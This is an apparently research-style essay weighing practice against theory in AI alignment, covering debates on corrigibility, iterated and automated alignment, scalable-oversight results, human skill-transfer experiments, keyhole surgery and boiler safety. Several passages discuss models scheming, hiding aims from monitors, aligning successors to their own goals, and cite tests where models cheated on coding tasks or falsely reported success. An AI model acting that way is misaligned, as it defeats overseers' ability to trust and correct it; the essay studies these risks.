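Cotra showed a draft to Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for theoretical work. Yudkowsky was more positive than she had expected and agreed with the passage about prototypes. He mainly objected that her projects treated the model as a black box. GPT-3, the language model she used as her example, plainly contained a lot of medical knowledge, and he would have preferred research into where that knowledge was and how to make the model use it.

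Yudkowsky also worried about what people would conclude from a success. If a method helped untrained judges get answers that experts later confirmed, he would want to know whether it worked only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, had searched only a little for answers that would please the judges, or had not changed its situation by acting. He wanted researchers to record such conditions along with their results. This would take practitioners little effort and would turn some of their craft into explicit theory.

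Yudkowsky also doubted that practice adapts quickly. For a long time, researchers built neural networks from units that applied the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to an input x. By his estimate, it took decades to switch to ReLU, which returns the larger of x and 0 and often works better. He expected people to be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids when it mattered. The example weakens the case for practice, since those researchers could run as many harmless trials as their computers allowed and still missed something simple. It does little to support theory either, since theorists could have suggested ReLU at any time.

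Hubinger thought that a team that has to produce good medical advice would spend most of its time on engineering unrelated to alignment, while a team that simply tries to get honest answers out of a model could test many more ideas. Cotra replied that a call for honesty would lead people to correct mistakes that anyone can see, when the interesting cases are those in which the model knows more than its judges. Hubinger agreed that this was a good point and became more favourable to Cotra's approach, though he still expected it to involve a lot of useless product work.

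### When the first trial is decisive

*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, includes the claim that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". It also gives a reason to expect few tries shortly before that one. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, passed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day. If general systems improved as abruptly, practitioners would have hardly any time to work with nearly dangerous models.

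In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that researchers can prepare for a first try even if it is decisive. They already have small models of alignment failures, standards they can't yet meet for understanding networks, and open theoretical questions, and he thinks each of these helps them recognize bad ideas. He applies this even to deception. Failing to solve it would hide every other problem, but researchers can study it in advance, and solving it would make the other problems visible. He still thinks that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision, and that if the problem is severe and appears quickly, it would be better to start with a plan that at least works on paper.

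An invented example shows what depends on this. Suppose practitioners meet a new kind of system and have 20 trials with it. Working by craft they fail 40% of the time at first, and the rate halves every five trials, to 20%, 10% and finally 5%. Their average over all 20 trials is (40 + 20 + 10 + 5)/4 = 18.75%. A second team follows a theory that it never revises. It fails 5% of the time if the theory's assumptions hold and 60% of the time if they don't. If q is the chance that they don't, this team should expect a failure rate, in per cent, of

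5(1 − q) + 60q = 5 + 55q.

Setting this equal to the craft team's rate gives the largest q at which theory is still the better choice.

| Trials that count | Craft's failure rate | Theory does better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 40% | 64% |
| The first 10 | 30% | 45% |
| All 20 | 18.75% | 25% |
| The last 5 | 5% | never |

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the theory rests on a false assumption should follow the theory if only the first trial matters, and should prefer craft if all 20 trials matter equally. So two people who agree on every number here could still disagree about what to do if only one of them thinks the first trial is decisive.

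Christiano's distinction is about which trial is the critical one. If people can first do 15 safe trials on similar enough systems, the critical trial is number 16, where the failure rate is 5%, and no version of this theory achieves a lower one. If the earlier systems differ in the way that matters, the critical trial is number 1 again, however much people have practiced.

The example is unfair to theorists, who do revise their theories. It also allows only one approach throughout, though people could follow the theory for the early trials and switch to craft later. And it leaves out the size of the losses. If every one of the 20 trials could be fatal, the craft team would survive them all only about 1% of the time, and the theory team about 36% of the time even if its assumptions were true, so it would not be sensible for either team to start.

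In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms tries to imagine the safe trials in detail. He is answering Wentworth, who thinks the usual cycle of trying and fixing breaks down for alignment. Harms pictures Yunna, an AI system from his novel that runs as thousands of cooperating copies and is about as able as a thousand fast-thinking people with an IQ of 150. Yunna is roughly corrigible, meaning that it mostly lets people correct it or shut it down, though its understanding of corrigibility is flawed. Its operators decide how many copies run, read its reasoning, examine its internal workings and set traps for it. Harms asks whether they could carefully improve it until it was fully corrigible.

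Harms gives rough odds that each of three groups of dangers would ruin the project: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is. If these are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. It could be as high as 30% if the dangers tended to occur together, or zero if they mostly occurred separately. Harms describes his estimate as thinking out loud, and concludes only that nobody can know beforehand that the project would fail.

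Wentworth replied that training acts on a model's output and not directly on how it thinks. A model that reports searching its own mind for bad intentions gets the same reward whether or not it has searched. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A pupil who solves 23x − 8 = −x might be cheating, but the teacher can set harder problems, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each pass is some evidence that the pupil understands. Wentworth answered that people who use such indirect measures are usually not measuring what they think they are, and would do better to ignore those measures.

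That is too strong as a general rule. The Wrights' model wings were a very useful indirect measure of how a glider would fly, but the brothers could check whether the tunnel's results were accurate by comparing them with their own kites and gliders. Yunna's operators could make the same comparison for ordinary behaviour, but not for what Yunna would do with a real chance to take control.

Practice can adapt quickly only once someone has started it, and there has been little so far. In an interview recorded in October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal to train for corrigibility alone, and he asked for collaborators.

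### Using each model to align the next

In the most ambitious version of the argument, AI systems do much of the practical work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this plan before criticising it. People first build an AI agent that can do experimental alignment work, and confirm that it is not scheming (pursuing a hidden aim). The agent and human researchers then study how to align a slightly more capable successor, and estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, they put the successor to work on the next one. People hand over more of the research at each step, and no step involves a large jump in capability.

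Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks current strategies will be enough, compared aligning successive models to mathematical induction in an online exchange with Hubinger. He argued that some existing models are already well aligned, which establishes the first case, and that each aligned model can supervise one only slightly smarter than itself. Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope, but pointed out that Anthropic, where he works, still relied heavily on people to catch problems. He added that a misaligned model would not need to take over the world itself if it could align its successor to its own aims.

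They also disagreed about whether the gaps between successive models stay small. Hubinger thought the gaps were growing because progress is exponential. Another participant objected that this depends on the units. If the length of task that models can complete doubles at a steady rate, the gap between successive models grows when measured in hours and stays the same when measured in doublings. A graph can't show which of these units reflects the difficulty of supervision.

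In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) measured how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games, then calculated what would happen if each successfully overseen model became the trusted overseer of the next. The gap in general ability was 400 Elo points, a lead that would let a chess player expect to score about ten points for every one of the opponent's. At that gap, the process succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer had to find a back door in computer code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. The results cover only four games and the models of early 2025, so the exact figures should not count for much now. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that supervision works more or less automatically if people go step by step.

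Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming. Alignment research involves judgements that have no clear test and that people get systematically wrong. One is how much people can infer from a safe experiment about a system that could do serious harm. Another is how to combine pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions. A hundred reassuring studies by copies of one model may all contain the same mistake, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single study. People could then approve the next agent based on a convincing but wrong safety assessment.

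Human researchers make such mistakes too, but AI agents' mistakes may be harder to find, partly because training removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch, as Wentworth argued of RLHF. Some will also be mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might tip off the model under test by saving a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py. In physics, later experiments would expose many errors of this kind, but in alignment research they might go unnoticed until a misaligned system is released.

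How bad this is depends on whether warning signs appear in time. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in another online discussion, expected any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one model to the next, so researchers would see it long before it was dangerous on a large scale. Ryan Greenblatt described a case in which researchers would not get this early warning. In his case, models above some level of ability can reliably hide their aims, and only much more capable models could take over. Researchers could study scheming models below the first level, but their methods would have to keep working up to the second. Greenblatt called the case fairly pessimistic but not totally implausible, and Barak agreed that scheming is among the harder things to study.

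### What AI assistance speeds up

If AI systems help with research, both the practitioners and the theorists in the invented example get faster, though perhaps not equally. Agents can write code, run experiments and try to break safety measures around the clock. People relearn quickly when trials take little effort and the results are clear, as surgeons did with keyhole surgery. AI assistance reduces the effort of many trials but doesn't make their results clearer. The models of early 2026 were also unreliable assistants on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

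The systems that people are trying to align will also change faster. Christiano expects that AI able to double the pace of AI research would greatly speed up alignment research too. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect capabilities research to speed up more. Agents are good at work with a clear target, such as repeatedly training models and scoring them on a benchmark, and alignment has fewer such targets. Practitioners might therefore run far more trials per month but still complete fewer useful ones on each new kind of system before the next one arrives.

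Practice no longer looks certain to adapt faster than theory. In 2026, AI systems proved famous open conjectures and computers checked the proofs step by step, so formal work that once took decades may now take weeks. Simon and colleagues point out that theories of deep learning are also unusually easy to test, because researchers can record every number inside a network as it trains. A theorist with AI assistance could derive a prediction and test it on the same day.

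A proof checker, however, confirms only that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. It can't check whether a definition of corrigibility describes what people want from an AI system, and Harms admits that nobody can yet write a formula that does. The theory that Simon and colleagues see emerging won't supply one either. They expect it to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning without help from researchers who study what the parts of a network represent.

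MIRI looked for a formula for corrigibility and did not find one. Christiano regards this as weak evidence that none exists, since very few people have tried. AI systems could help by proposing thousands of candidate definitions and proving what follows from each, because one unacceptable consequence is enough to reject a definition. But somebody still has to recognise that the consequence is unacceptable, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people and AI systems to get that kind of judgement wrong.

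## Experiments on whether people's skills transfer to changed tasks

The arguments so far depend partly on claims about people that psychologists can test. If skill works only under the conditions in which people acquired it, practised people should do badly when the task changes. If theory applies more widely, those who also know why their method works should do better. Psychologists have run experiments like this for more than a century, mostly with schoolchildren, students and game players.

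In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who practised judging sizes or noticing small details improved only a little at anything beyond that exact ability. Many teachers at the time believed that Latin and mathematics strengthened the mind in general. Thorndike concluded that improvement in one task carries over to another only as far as the two have elements in common. Practice at addition helps with multiplication, for instance, because multiplying involves adding.

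Thorndike also counted ideas of method and general principles as elements, so this is weaker support for the view that skill is local than it sounds. On his account, a researcher's habit of varying one setting at a time would be an element shared by work on any two AI models. His theory therefore predicts very little unless someone lists the shared elements before the test.

### Aiming at a target under water

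In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd described an experiment in which fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it seemed to be. One group heard a full explanation of refraction, while the other learned only by throwing. The two groups did about equally well at first. When the experimenters reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who had not heard the explanation became very confused and kept making large errors, while the others adjusted quickly.

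This is the classic result in favour of theory, but it rests on little more than Judd's description. He gave no scores and did not say how many boys took part or what the explanation contained. Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried something similar in 1941 and found that darts tended to bounce off the water. Their boys also missed a seven-inch target eight feet away in 1,520 of 3,400 throws. With an air gun, boys missed a smaller and more distant target 4 times in 420, so they switched to the gun.

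Ninety boys aged about fourteen took part, in three groups of thirty. Each boy shot at a target under six inches of water until he hit it three times in a row, then did the same at two inches. One group got no explanation. Another read a short account of why a rock in a lake appears in the wrong place. The third read the same account plus a sentence stating that the deeper the lake is, the farther the real rock is from where it seems to be.

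The size of the displacement follows from the law of refraction:

d = h(tan θ − tan φ), where sin φ = sin θ / 1.33.

Here h is the depth of the water, θ is the angle between the boy's line of sight and the vertical, φ is the angle of the light's path under water, and 1.33 is the refractive index of water. For a boy of average height θ was 51 degrees, which makes d about 3.1 inches at the greater depth and 1.0 inch at the smaller one. A shot within 0.69 inches of the centre counted as a hit. A boy who had learned to correct by 3.1 inches, and did the same in the shallower water, would be off by about 2.1 inches and miss.

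| Group | Average trials to succeed at six inches | Average trials at two inches | Trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Explanation with the sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

At two inches, the boys given the fullest explanation needed 1.40 fewer trials than the untaught boys, a saving of 23 per cent. This was the only comparison with the untaught boys in which the difference was more than twice its standard error. Hendrickson and Schroeder took their results to confirm that theory helps transfer, but the last column makes that doubtful, because all three groups improved by about three trials from one depth to the other. The taught boys' lead was nearly the same before and after the change. Theory looks better for transfer only if the improvement is expressed as a percentage, because the taught boys needed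 fewer trials to begin with. The untaught boys had clearly carried something over, presumably the idea that the target was not where it appeared, though Judd's account implied that they would flounder.

The single sentence on depth helped at least as much as the rest of the explanation. It lowered the average by 0.77 trials at six inches and 0.74 at two, while the general account lowered it by 0.60 and 0.66. Hendrickson and Schroeder could write that sentence because they knew which feature of the task they were about to change and that the physics was right. Someone preparing for a much more capable AI system doesn't know which features will change or whether their theory is right. No group learned a plausible but false theory of refraction, so the experiment did not measure how much a wrong theory would have hurt performance.

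Only four of the ninety boys solved the six-inch problem with their first shot, two from the thirty who had read nothing and two from the sixty who had read about refraction. The sixty had read that the target's position was deceptive but not how far to correct for it, so they still had to find that out by missing. A boy with the formula and a ruler could have calculated the correction. A theory probably has to supply numbers to help on the first try.

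### Familiar signals that need a new response

By 1949 there had been enough experiments for Charles Osgood to sort changes in a task by whether earlier learning helps or hurts. In many of the experiments, people memorised pairs of nonsense syllables. Those who had learned to answer *req* with *kiv* then found it easier than usual to learn to answer *reb* with *kiv*, but harder to learn to answer *req* with *vor*. So earlier learning tends to help when people give an old response to a new signal, especially if the new signal resembles the old one, and tends to interfere when they have to give a new response to an old signal.

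For a researcher who tunes RLHF, the worst change would then be one that leaves her measurements looking the same, as when reward scores keep rising after the judges have stopped being reliable. She would have to respond differently to a sign she has trusted for years. A system with unfamiliar measurements might be easier to learn because it would trigger fewer old habits.

General improvement can also hide interference. Bugelski had people learn a list of ten pairs, then three more lists with the same first syllables and new answers. They didn't get worse from list to list, and may have got very slightly better, but when they went back to the original list, they did markedly worse than before. Osgood argued that people in such experiments also learn how to learn lists, which masks the interference. Similarly, a laboratory's staff could get faster at finding new recipes while their older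 habits interfere unnoticed.

Abraham Luchins produced the best-known case of a habit hiding a better answer. His 1942 problems asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. In a typical one the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the goal is 100. The solution is to fill the big jar, then pour off the first jar once and the small jar twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

After five problems that this long method could solve, people got problems that also had a shorter solution. For example, they could get 20 from jars of 23, 49 and 3 by the long method, 49 − 23 − 3 − 3, or by 23 − 3. *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80 per cent of people kept using the long method. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, such as getting 25 from jars of 28, 76 and 3. Of the people who had done the five practice problems,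 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of a group that had skipped them.

The habit formed after only five problems, so the result is better evidence about how quickly habits form than about expertise. People with thousands of hours of practice might be even more rigid, or they might know enough other methods to fall back on.

### Changing the rules for bridge players

In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Pretz, Naples and Sternberg, in a later review of research on problem solving, describe two kinds of rule change. When a surface rule changed, the experts still played much better than the novices. The deeper change was to the rule for who leads the next trick (a round in which each player puts down one card). It worsened the experts' play more than the novices', at least in the short run.

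Bilalić and colleagues report that the experts outperformed the novices in the modified game too, although the experts' performance dropped more. People often cite the larger drop as proof that expertise can be a handicap, but the experts started from a higher level and so had more to lose. The pattern was roughly that of one player dropping from 90 points to 70 and another from 50 to 45, where the first loses more but stays well ahead. For someone deciding whom to hire when the rules change, performance after the change matters more than the size of the drop.

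Bilalić and colleagues object instead that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, and that nobody is an expert in a game they have just met. This defends the idea of expertise by narrowing it. An AI laboratory still needs to know whether its staff's skill with old systems gives them an advantage with new ones.

In some other studies, experienced people did worse than less experienced people. Wiley (1998), in *Expertise as mental set*, cites a study in which accountants and novices read about a new tax rule that disallowed some standard business deductions. The expert accountants were less likely to apply it correctly. Wiley's own participants took a word-association test in which some items suggested a misleading baseball answer, and those who knew more about baseball did worse on these items. Such results do not always replicate. One team found that waitresses and bartenders judged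 the water level in a tilted glass less accurately than people with less experience serving drinks, but a more controlled replication found the opposite.

The accountants' difficulty looks the most relevant to AI. They followed the old rule even though they had the new one in writing in front of them, so a warning that conditions have changed may not be enough by itself.

### Chess masters and the better move

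Bilalić and colleagues tested experts within their own field by showing chess players a position with two ways to force a win. The "smothered mate", a pattern most serious players know, took five moves, and a less familiar win took three. The players had as long as they liked to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

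| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| 8 club players, two standard deviations above average | not tested | 63% |
| 8 club players, one above average | not tested | 13% |
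| 8 average club players | not tested | 0% |

When the chess experts could see a familiar solution, their performance fell to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The grandmasters did not show this effect. They also saw the familiar solution, a smothered mate, first, but then found the shorter win after a median of 7 seconds.

A separate group of twelve strong players predicted that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the short win, but none did. So experts may underestimate how badly a familiar answer will mislead their colleagues, and perhaps themselves.

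Part of the effect may be that people stop looking once they have a good answer. The candidate masters who missed the short win stopped searching after a median of 8 seconds. With the smothered mate removed, they needed two minutes on average to find the same moves. Bilalić and colleagues point out that successful players hadn't searched for longer than unsuccessful ones, so the grandmasters' advantage wasn't just patience. Still, the candidate masters might have succeeded if something had forced them to keep searching.

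Eye-tracking evidence makes persistence alone look less promising. Bilalić and colleagues (2010) found that a chess player's first idea steers attention towards information that fits it, even when the player believes he is looking for alternatives. The players' eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar solution. Similarly, a researcher who has decided that the learning rate caused a bad training run might look mainly at evidence about the learning rate while believing she is checking other explanations.

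Players in the 2008 study then looked for the best move in more ordinary positions. The top group, international masters and grandmasters, found it 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent. In one position the familiar move led to a forced loss, and a quarter of the top group failed to find the better one.

A last experiment tested twelve specialists in a single chess opening. All of them correctly judged a position where the standard plan works, then one where a bishop on a different square makes it a mistake. In the third position the bishop stayed on that different square, but other small changes made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters saw this, but none of the other seven players did. Most players mentioned the right plan and then rejected it, because they had learned that the bishop's position made it a mistake and couldn't tell that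 this was no longer true.

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise cures inflexibility. This is a fair reading of their chess results, though there were few players at each skill level. The conclusion is less reassuring outside chess. They attribute the strongest players' flexibility to knowing more chess, including rare patterns. Those players had built up that knowledge over many years of a game whose rules never changed, and nobody can have comparable experience with an AI system trained last month.

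Even within chess, a good part of an expert's skill is specific to particular openings. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) compared experts' performance on positions from openings they did and did not specialise in. Within their speciality, they performed about as well as players one standard deviation above them in general skill. They lose this advantage in other openings but still play at an expert level, since such players are typically several standard deviations above average.

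### Routine and adaptive experts

Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki proposed in 1986 that there are two kinds of expertise. A routine expert performs familiar procedures quickly and accurately as long as conditions stay the same. An adaptive expert also understands why the procedures work, so she can alter them or invent new ones when conditions change. For example, a cook who always thickens sauce with flour is stuck when the flour runs out, unless she knows that starch thickens the sauce and uses potatoes instead.

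They expected adaptive expertise to develop where the task keeps varying, where mistakes do little enough harm to allow experiment, and where other people value understanding as well as results. On this view, transfer depends partly on how someone practised. Our researcher could spend three years using a fixed routine to get good scores from one model family, or she could spend them working with several families, predicting what each change would do and finding out why her predictions failed. Either would make her an expert, but only the second would do much to prepare her for a new kind of model. A laboratory in a hurry to release products will tend to produce the first kind of expert, because working out why a fix worked takes extra time once the problem is gone.

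The claim that adaptive experts cope with change is empty if people are called "adaptive" because they coped with a change. A proper test has to identify adaptive experts before the change, for example by asking people to explain why their procedures work. The underwater target experiment is a small test of this kind, and in it understanding reduced the practice needed by about one trial.

Adaptive expertise also makes craft harder to separate from theory, because someone who knows why a procedure works has at least a rough theory of it. But that theory can be tacit, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a written one.

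### Where intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions fast. After a long attempt to work out where they disagreed, they reported in 2009 that they largely agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues people notice predict what happens, and people need enough practice, with adequate feedback, to learn those regularities. People can feel just as sure when the cues are worthless, so their confidence doesn't show that these conditions are met.

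*We Know More Than We Can Tell*, a book chapter on intuition, says that intuition is limited to its own domain because it needs feedback. A tennis professional, for example, may have excellent intuition for the perfect forehand but none for investment.

The RLHF researcher's work meets the two conditions for some judgements but not others. Her sense that a training run is about to fail can be trustworthy, since failed runs tend to look alike and she learns the outcome in hours or days. Her sense that a model is honest is less trustworthy, because if a model deceives her successfully, she gets no feedback or gets feedback that confirms her mistake. The two judgements may feel the same to her, since she made both on the same models in the same week. A change in kind can remove either condition, by changing what a cue indicates or by hiding the outcome.

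People's intuition can depend on context even after long practice with real outcomes. Lewandowsky and Kirsner (2000) found that expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread when they saw the same problem in a different context. One senior expert resolved the contradiction that had confused the others.

These findings would matter less if experts could tell when a task fell outside their expertise. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared how well experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment knew the limits of their own knowledge. The experts tended to do better and were generally less overconfident, but they still made systematic and important errors. This fits the weak form of the claim that experts get no warning when their skill stops applying.

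### How common distant transfer is

Psychologists call transfer "near" when the new task resembles the practised one and "far" when it does not. The largest body of evidence on far transfer comes from attempts to train the mind with games and exercises. Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, combined existing meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). Working memory training improved people's scores on other memory tests. But working memory training, chess, music and video games all had little or no effect on more distant skills, such as reasoning and language. After correcting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the researchers found that the average effect on distant tasks was zero. Gobet and Sala reached the same conclusion in a 2023 review, *Cognitive Training*, and advised researchers to work on near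 transfer instead.

Comparisons that don't correct for prior ability can make skills seem to transfer when they don't. Clarkson-Smith and Hartley (1990), in *The Game of Bridge as an Exercise in Working Memory and Reasoning*, found that bridge players did better than non-players on tests of working memory and reasoning. They acknowledged that people with good memories may be more likely to take up bridge. Similarly, an AI researcher who does well on every new model may owe this to her experience, or she may have been good at unfamiliar problems before she trained her first network.

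A more positive review, *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer et al., 2019), found that people who learned to program also did better on tasks such as mathematical problems and creative thinking. The average far-transfer effect was about 0.47 of a standard deviation, compared with 0.75 for near transfer. Averages like this can be too high if the comparison group doesn't take an equally engaging course, so the true far-transfer effect may well be lower.

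Even when training transfers, the advantage it gives may not last. In the 1930s M. C. Barlow gave schoolchildren about two weeks of lessons in analysing problems and drawing general conclusions, then tested them on interpreting fables. Their average rose from 3.28 correct answers to 5.35, while an untaught group stayed near 3.1. When Barlow retested some of the children a year later, the taught ones averaged 5.72 and the untaught ones 5.81. The lessons had given the children early what the others picked up within a year anyway. In AI, a head start of that length could still matter a great deal, because a generation of models may come and go in the meantime.

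Moving from one language model to the next is a much smaller change than moving from chess to school mathematics, because the mathematics of training, most of the software and many of the typical faults stay the same. The zero for far transfer is therefore not a forecast for AI researchers. *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) argued that researchers had used "far" for very different distances, and proposed measuring a change separately along several dimensions, such as subject, place, time and purpose. A new model family would be a near change on almost all of them. A system that surpasses its evaluators is a near change on most dimensions but a very far one on the reliability of feedback, and no review has measured how that affects skill.

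### Targets that stay still

The people in these experiments mastered the changed tasks because the tasks did not change again while they were learning. Water kept bending light the same way after a boy had worked out where to aim, and Luchins did not redesign his jar problems to exploit a habit he had noticed in one person. The bridge players' computer opponent responded to their cards, but the altered rules stayed as Frensch and Sternberg had set them. Each further trial therefore gave people more information about the same problem, and they made fewer errors.

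An AI system under training may behave differently because of what its developers have learned. If the researcher gets better at spotting one kind of bad answer and trains against it, the training favours bad answers of kinds she can't yet spot, so her skill helps to cause the change that makes it stop working. Her success rate on known faults could rise from month to month, as the boys' did, while the remaining faults get harder for her in particular to see.

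## Cases in which practice was carried into new conditions

The psychologists who moved the underwater target knew exactly what they had changed, but a surgeon or engineer who takes a familiar method into new conditions usually has to find that out, and people may get hurt first. This applies to keyhole gallbladder surgery, high-pressure boilers, long bridges and nuclear weapons, which differ greatly in how soon practitioners could learn that something was wrong. A surgeon might find out within days, while an American weapons designer who started work after 1992 may never know.

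### Gallbladder surgery through small holes

For about a century, surgeons removed diseased gallbladders through a long cut in the abdomen. In the late 1980s, many began operating through a few small holes instead, using a camera and long instruments. The disease and the anatomy were the same, but surgeons now looked at a flat picture on a screen and could no longer feel the tissue with their fingers.

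To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon has to cut the cystic duct, which drains it, without damaging the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. Mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct is the most common cause of major injury, according to *Diagnosis and management of biliary complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy*. This is close to the worst case in Osgood's review, in which an old signal needs a new response. The surgeon sees a tube that seems to lead out of the gallbladder, as she has hundreds of times, but from the laparoscope's angle it may be the common bile duct.

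The Southern Surgeons Club, a group of American surgeons, published its early results in *A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (1991). Bile duct injuries occurred in 2.2 per cent of the first 13 patients that each surgical group treated, and in 0.1 per cent of later patients. There were only seven injuries in all, about six among some 260 early patients and one among roughly 1,250 later ones, so the exact ratio between the two rates means little.

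A larger study of the club's surgeons, *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, found the same pattern. Fifty-five surgeons did 8,839 operations and caused 15 bile duct injuries, 90 per cent of them within a surgeon's first 30 cases. There were at most 1,650 of these early cases (55 × 30), so the injury rate was at least 0.8 per cent in the early cases and at most about 0.03 per cent afterwards.

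Experienced surgeons did much worse at first than they did a few months later, although they already knew the anatomy and the disease. But some of their old skill clearly carried over. In 72 of the 1,518 operations, the surgeons switched from the keyhole method to open surgery, most often because inflammation kept them from identifying the anatomy. They recognized when they couldn't tell where they were, and they already knew another way to operate. Neither study compared them with beginners who had never done the open operation, so how much their experience helped is unknown.

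Relearning did not stop at a fixed number of cases. *Bile duct complications after laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Adams, Borowicz and colleagues, 1993) describes 16 patients with complications who had been referred by other doctors. Surgeons who had already done more than 13 keyhole operations had caused 71 per cent of the injuries, so the risk did not end with a surgeon's first 13 cases. This doesn't contradict the club's figures, because experienced surgeons soon do most of the operations and can cause most of the injuries even at a low rate.

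The profession also improved less than the individual curves suggest. *Complications of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1993), a survey of American hospitals, found an injury rate of 0.6 per cent in 77,604 cases, with lower rates at hospitals that had done more than 100 of the operations. *Bile duct injury after laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1998), which pooled American reports from 1989 to 1995, found major injuries in 0.50 per cent of 114,005 cases. These rates are several times the club's figure for later patients, probably in part because new surgeons kept starting, and each had to build the skill through their own early cases.

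It is hard to say how much worse this was than open surgery. *Comparison of laparoscopic cholecystectomy with open cholecystectomy in a single center* found one injury in 1,283 open operations and three in 1,107 keyhole ones at the same hospital, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Surgeons in the national survey recognised half of the bile duct injuries only after the operation. A surgeon could finish an operation believing that all had gone well, but she would find out soon enough, when the patient fell ill and came back. In 1995 Steven Strasberg and colleagues also put part of what surgeons had learned into a written rule. Before cutting anything, the surgeon should clear away tissue until she can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. A newcomer can follow that rule without first injuring anyone, although she still needs practice to recognise when she has satisfied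 it.

### What made high-pressure boilers safer

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the steam engine as one example of a technology that needed theory, in this case thermodynamics, to be made safe, but the history fits this claim only loosely.

James Watt's engines ran on steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. From about 1800, the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick used much higher pressures, which made engines smaller but made a weak boiler plate potentially deadly. In 1803 one of his boilers exploded at Greenwich, killing several men. Trevithick blamed the attendants. He added a second safety valve they could not tamper with and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low. He made these changes about two decades before Carnot's theory of heat engines, and the laws of thermodynamics took shape only around 1850.

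The theory that a boilermaker most needed was mechanical. In a cylinder of radius r, steam at pressure p pushes the two halves apart with a force of 2pr on each unit of length, and two thicknesses of plate, 2t, hold them together. The stress in the plate is therefore

σ = pr / t.

In a boiler five feet across, with plates three eighths of an inch thick and steam at 100 pounds per square inch, the stress is 100 × 30 / 0.375 = 8,000 pounds per square inch. Wrought iron broke at roughly 50,000, but the engineer William Fairbairn found that a seam with a single row of rivets had only about 56 per cent of the plate's strength, or 28,000. The boiler should then burst at about 350 pounds per square inch, or at about 175 if rust has eaten away half the thickness at a seam.

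The formula also suggests a safer design, with the water in many narrow tubes, because a smaller radius means less stress. But nobody can use it to work out how thick an old plate is today, so someone has to get inside the boiler and check.

Bad theories did some harm. In the early nineteenth century, many people thought that boilers exploded because water touching red-hot iron gave off hydrogen. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test such ideas. Its researchers found no explosive gas and showed that a gradual rise in steam pressure could burst a boiler violently. They also found a fault in a trusted safety device, an alloy plug meant to melt if the boiler overheated. Pressure could squeeze out the part of the alloy that melted first, leaving a plug that melted only at a higher temperature.

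The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), describes how long it took to turn such findings into rules. An 1838 American law required inspections of steamboat boilers but gave inspectors no proper standards. A second law, in 1852, required a yearly test with water at one and a half times the working pressure, limited the working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch, and made manufacturers stamp their plates. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test usually leaks rather than explodes. Insurers later ran their own inspections, and after an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, engineers drew up a national boiler code.

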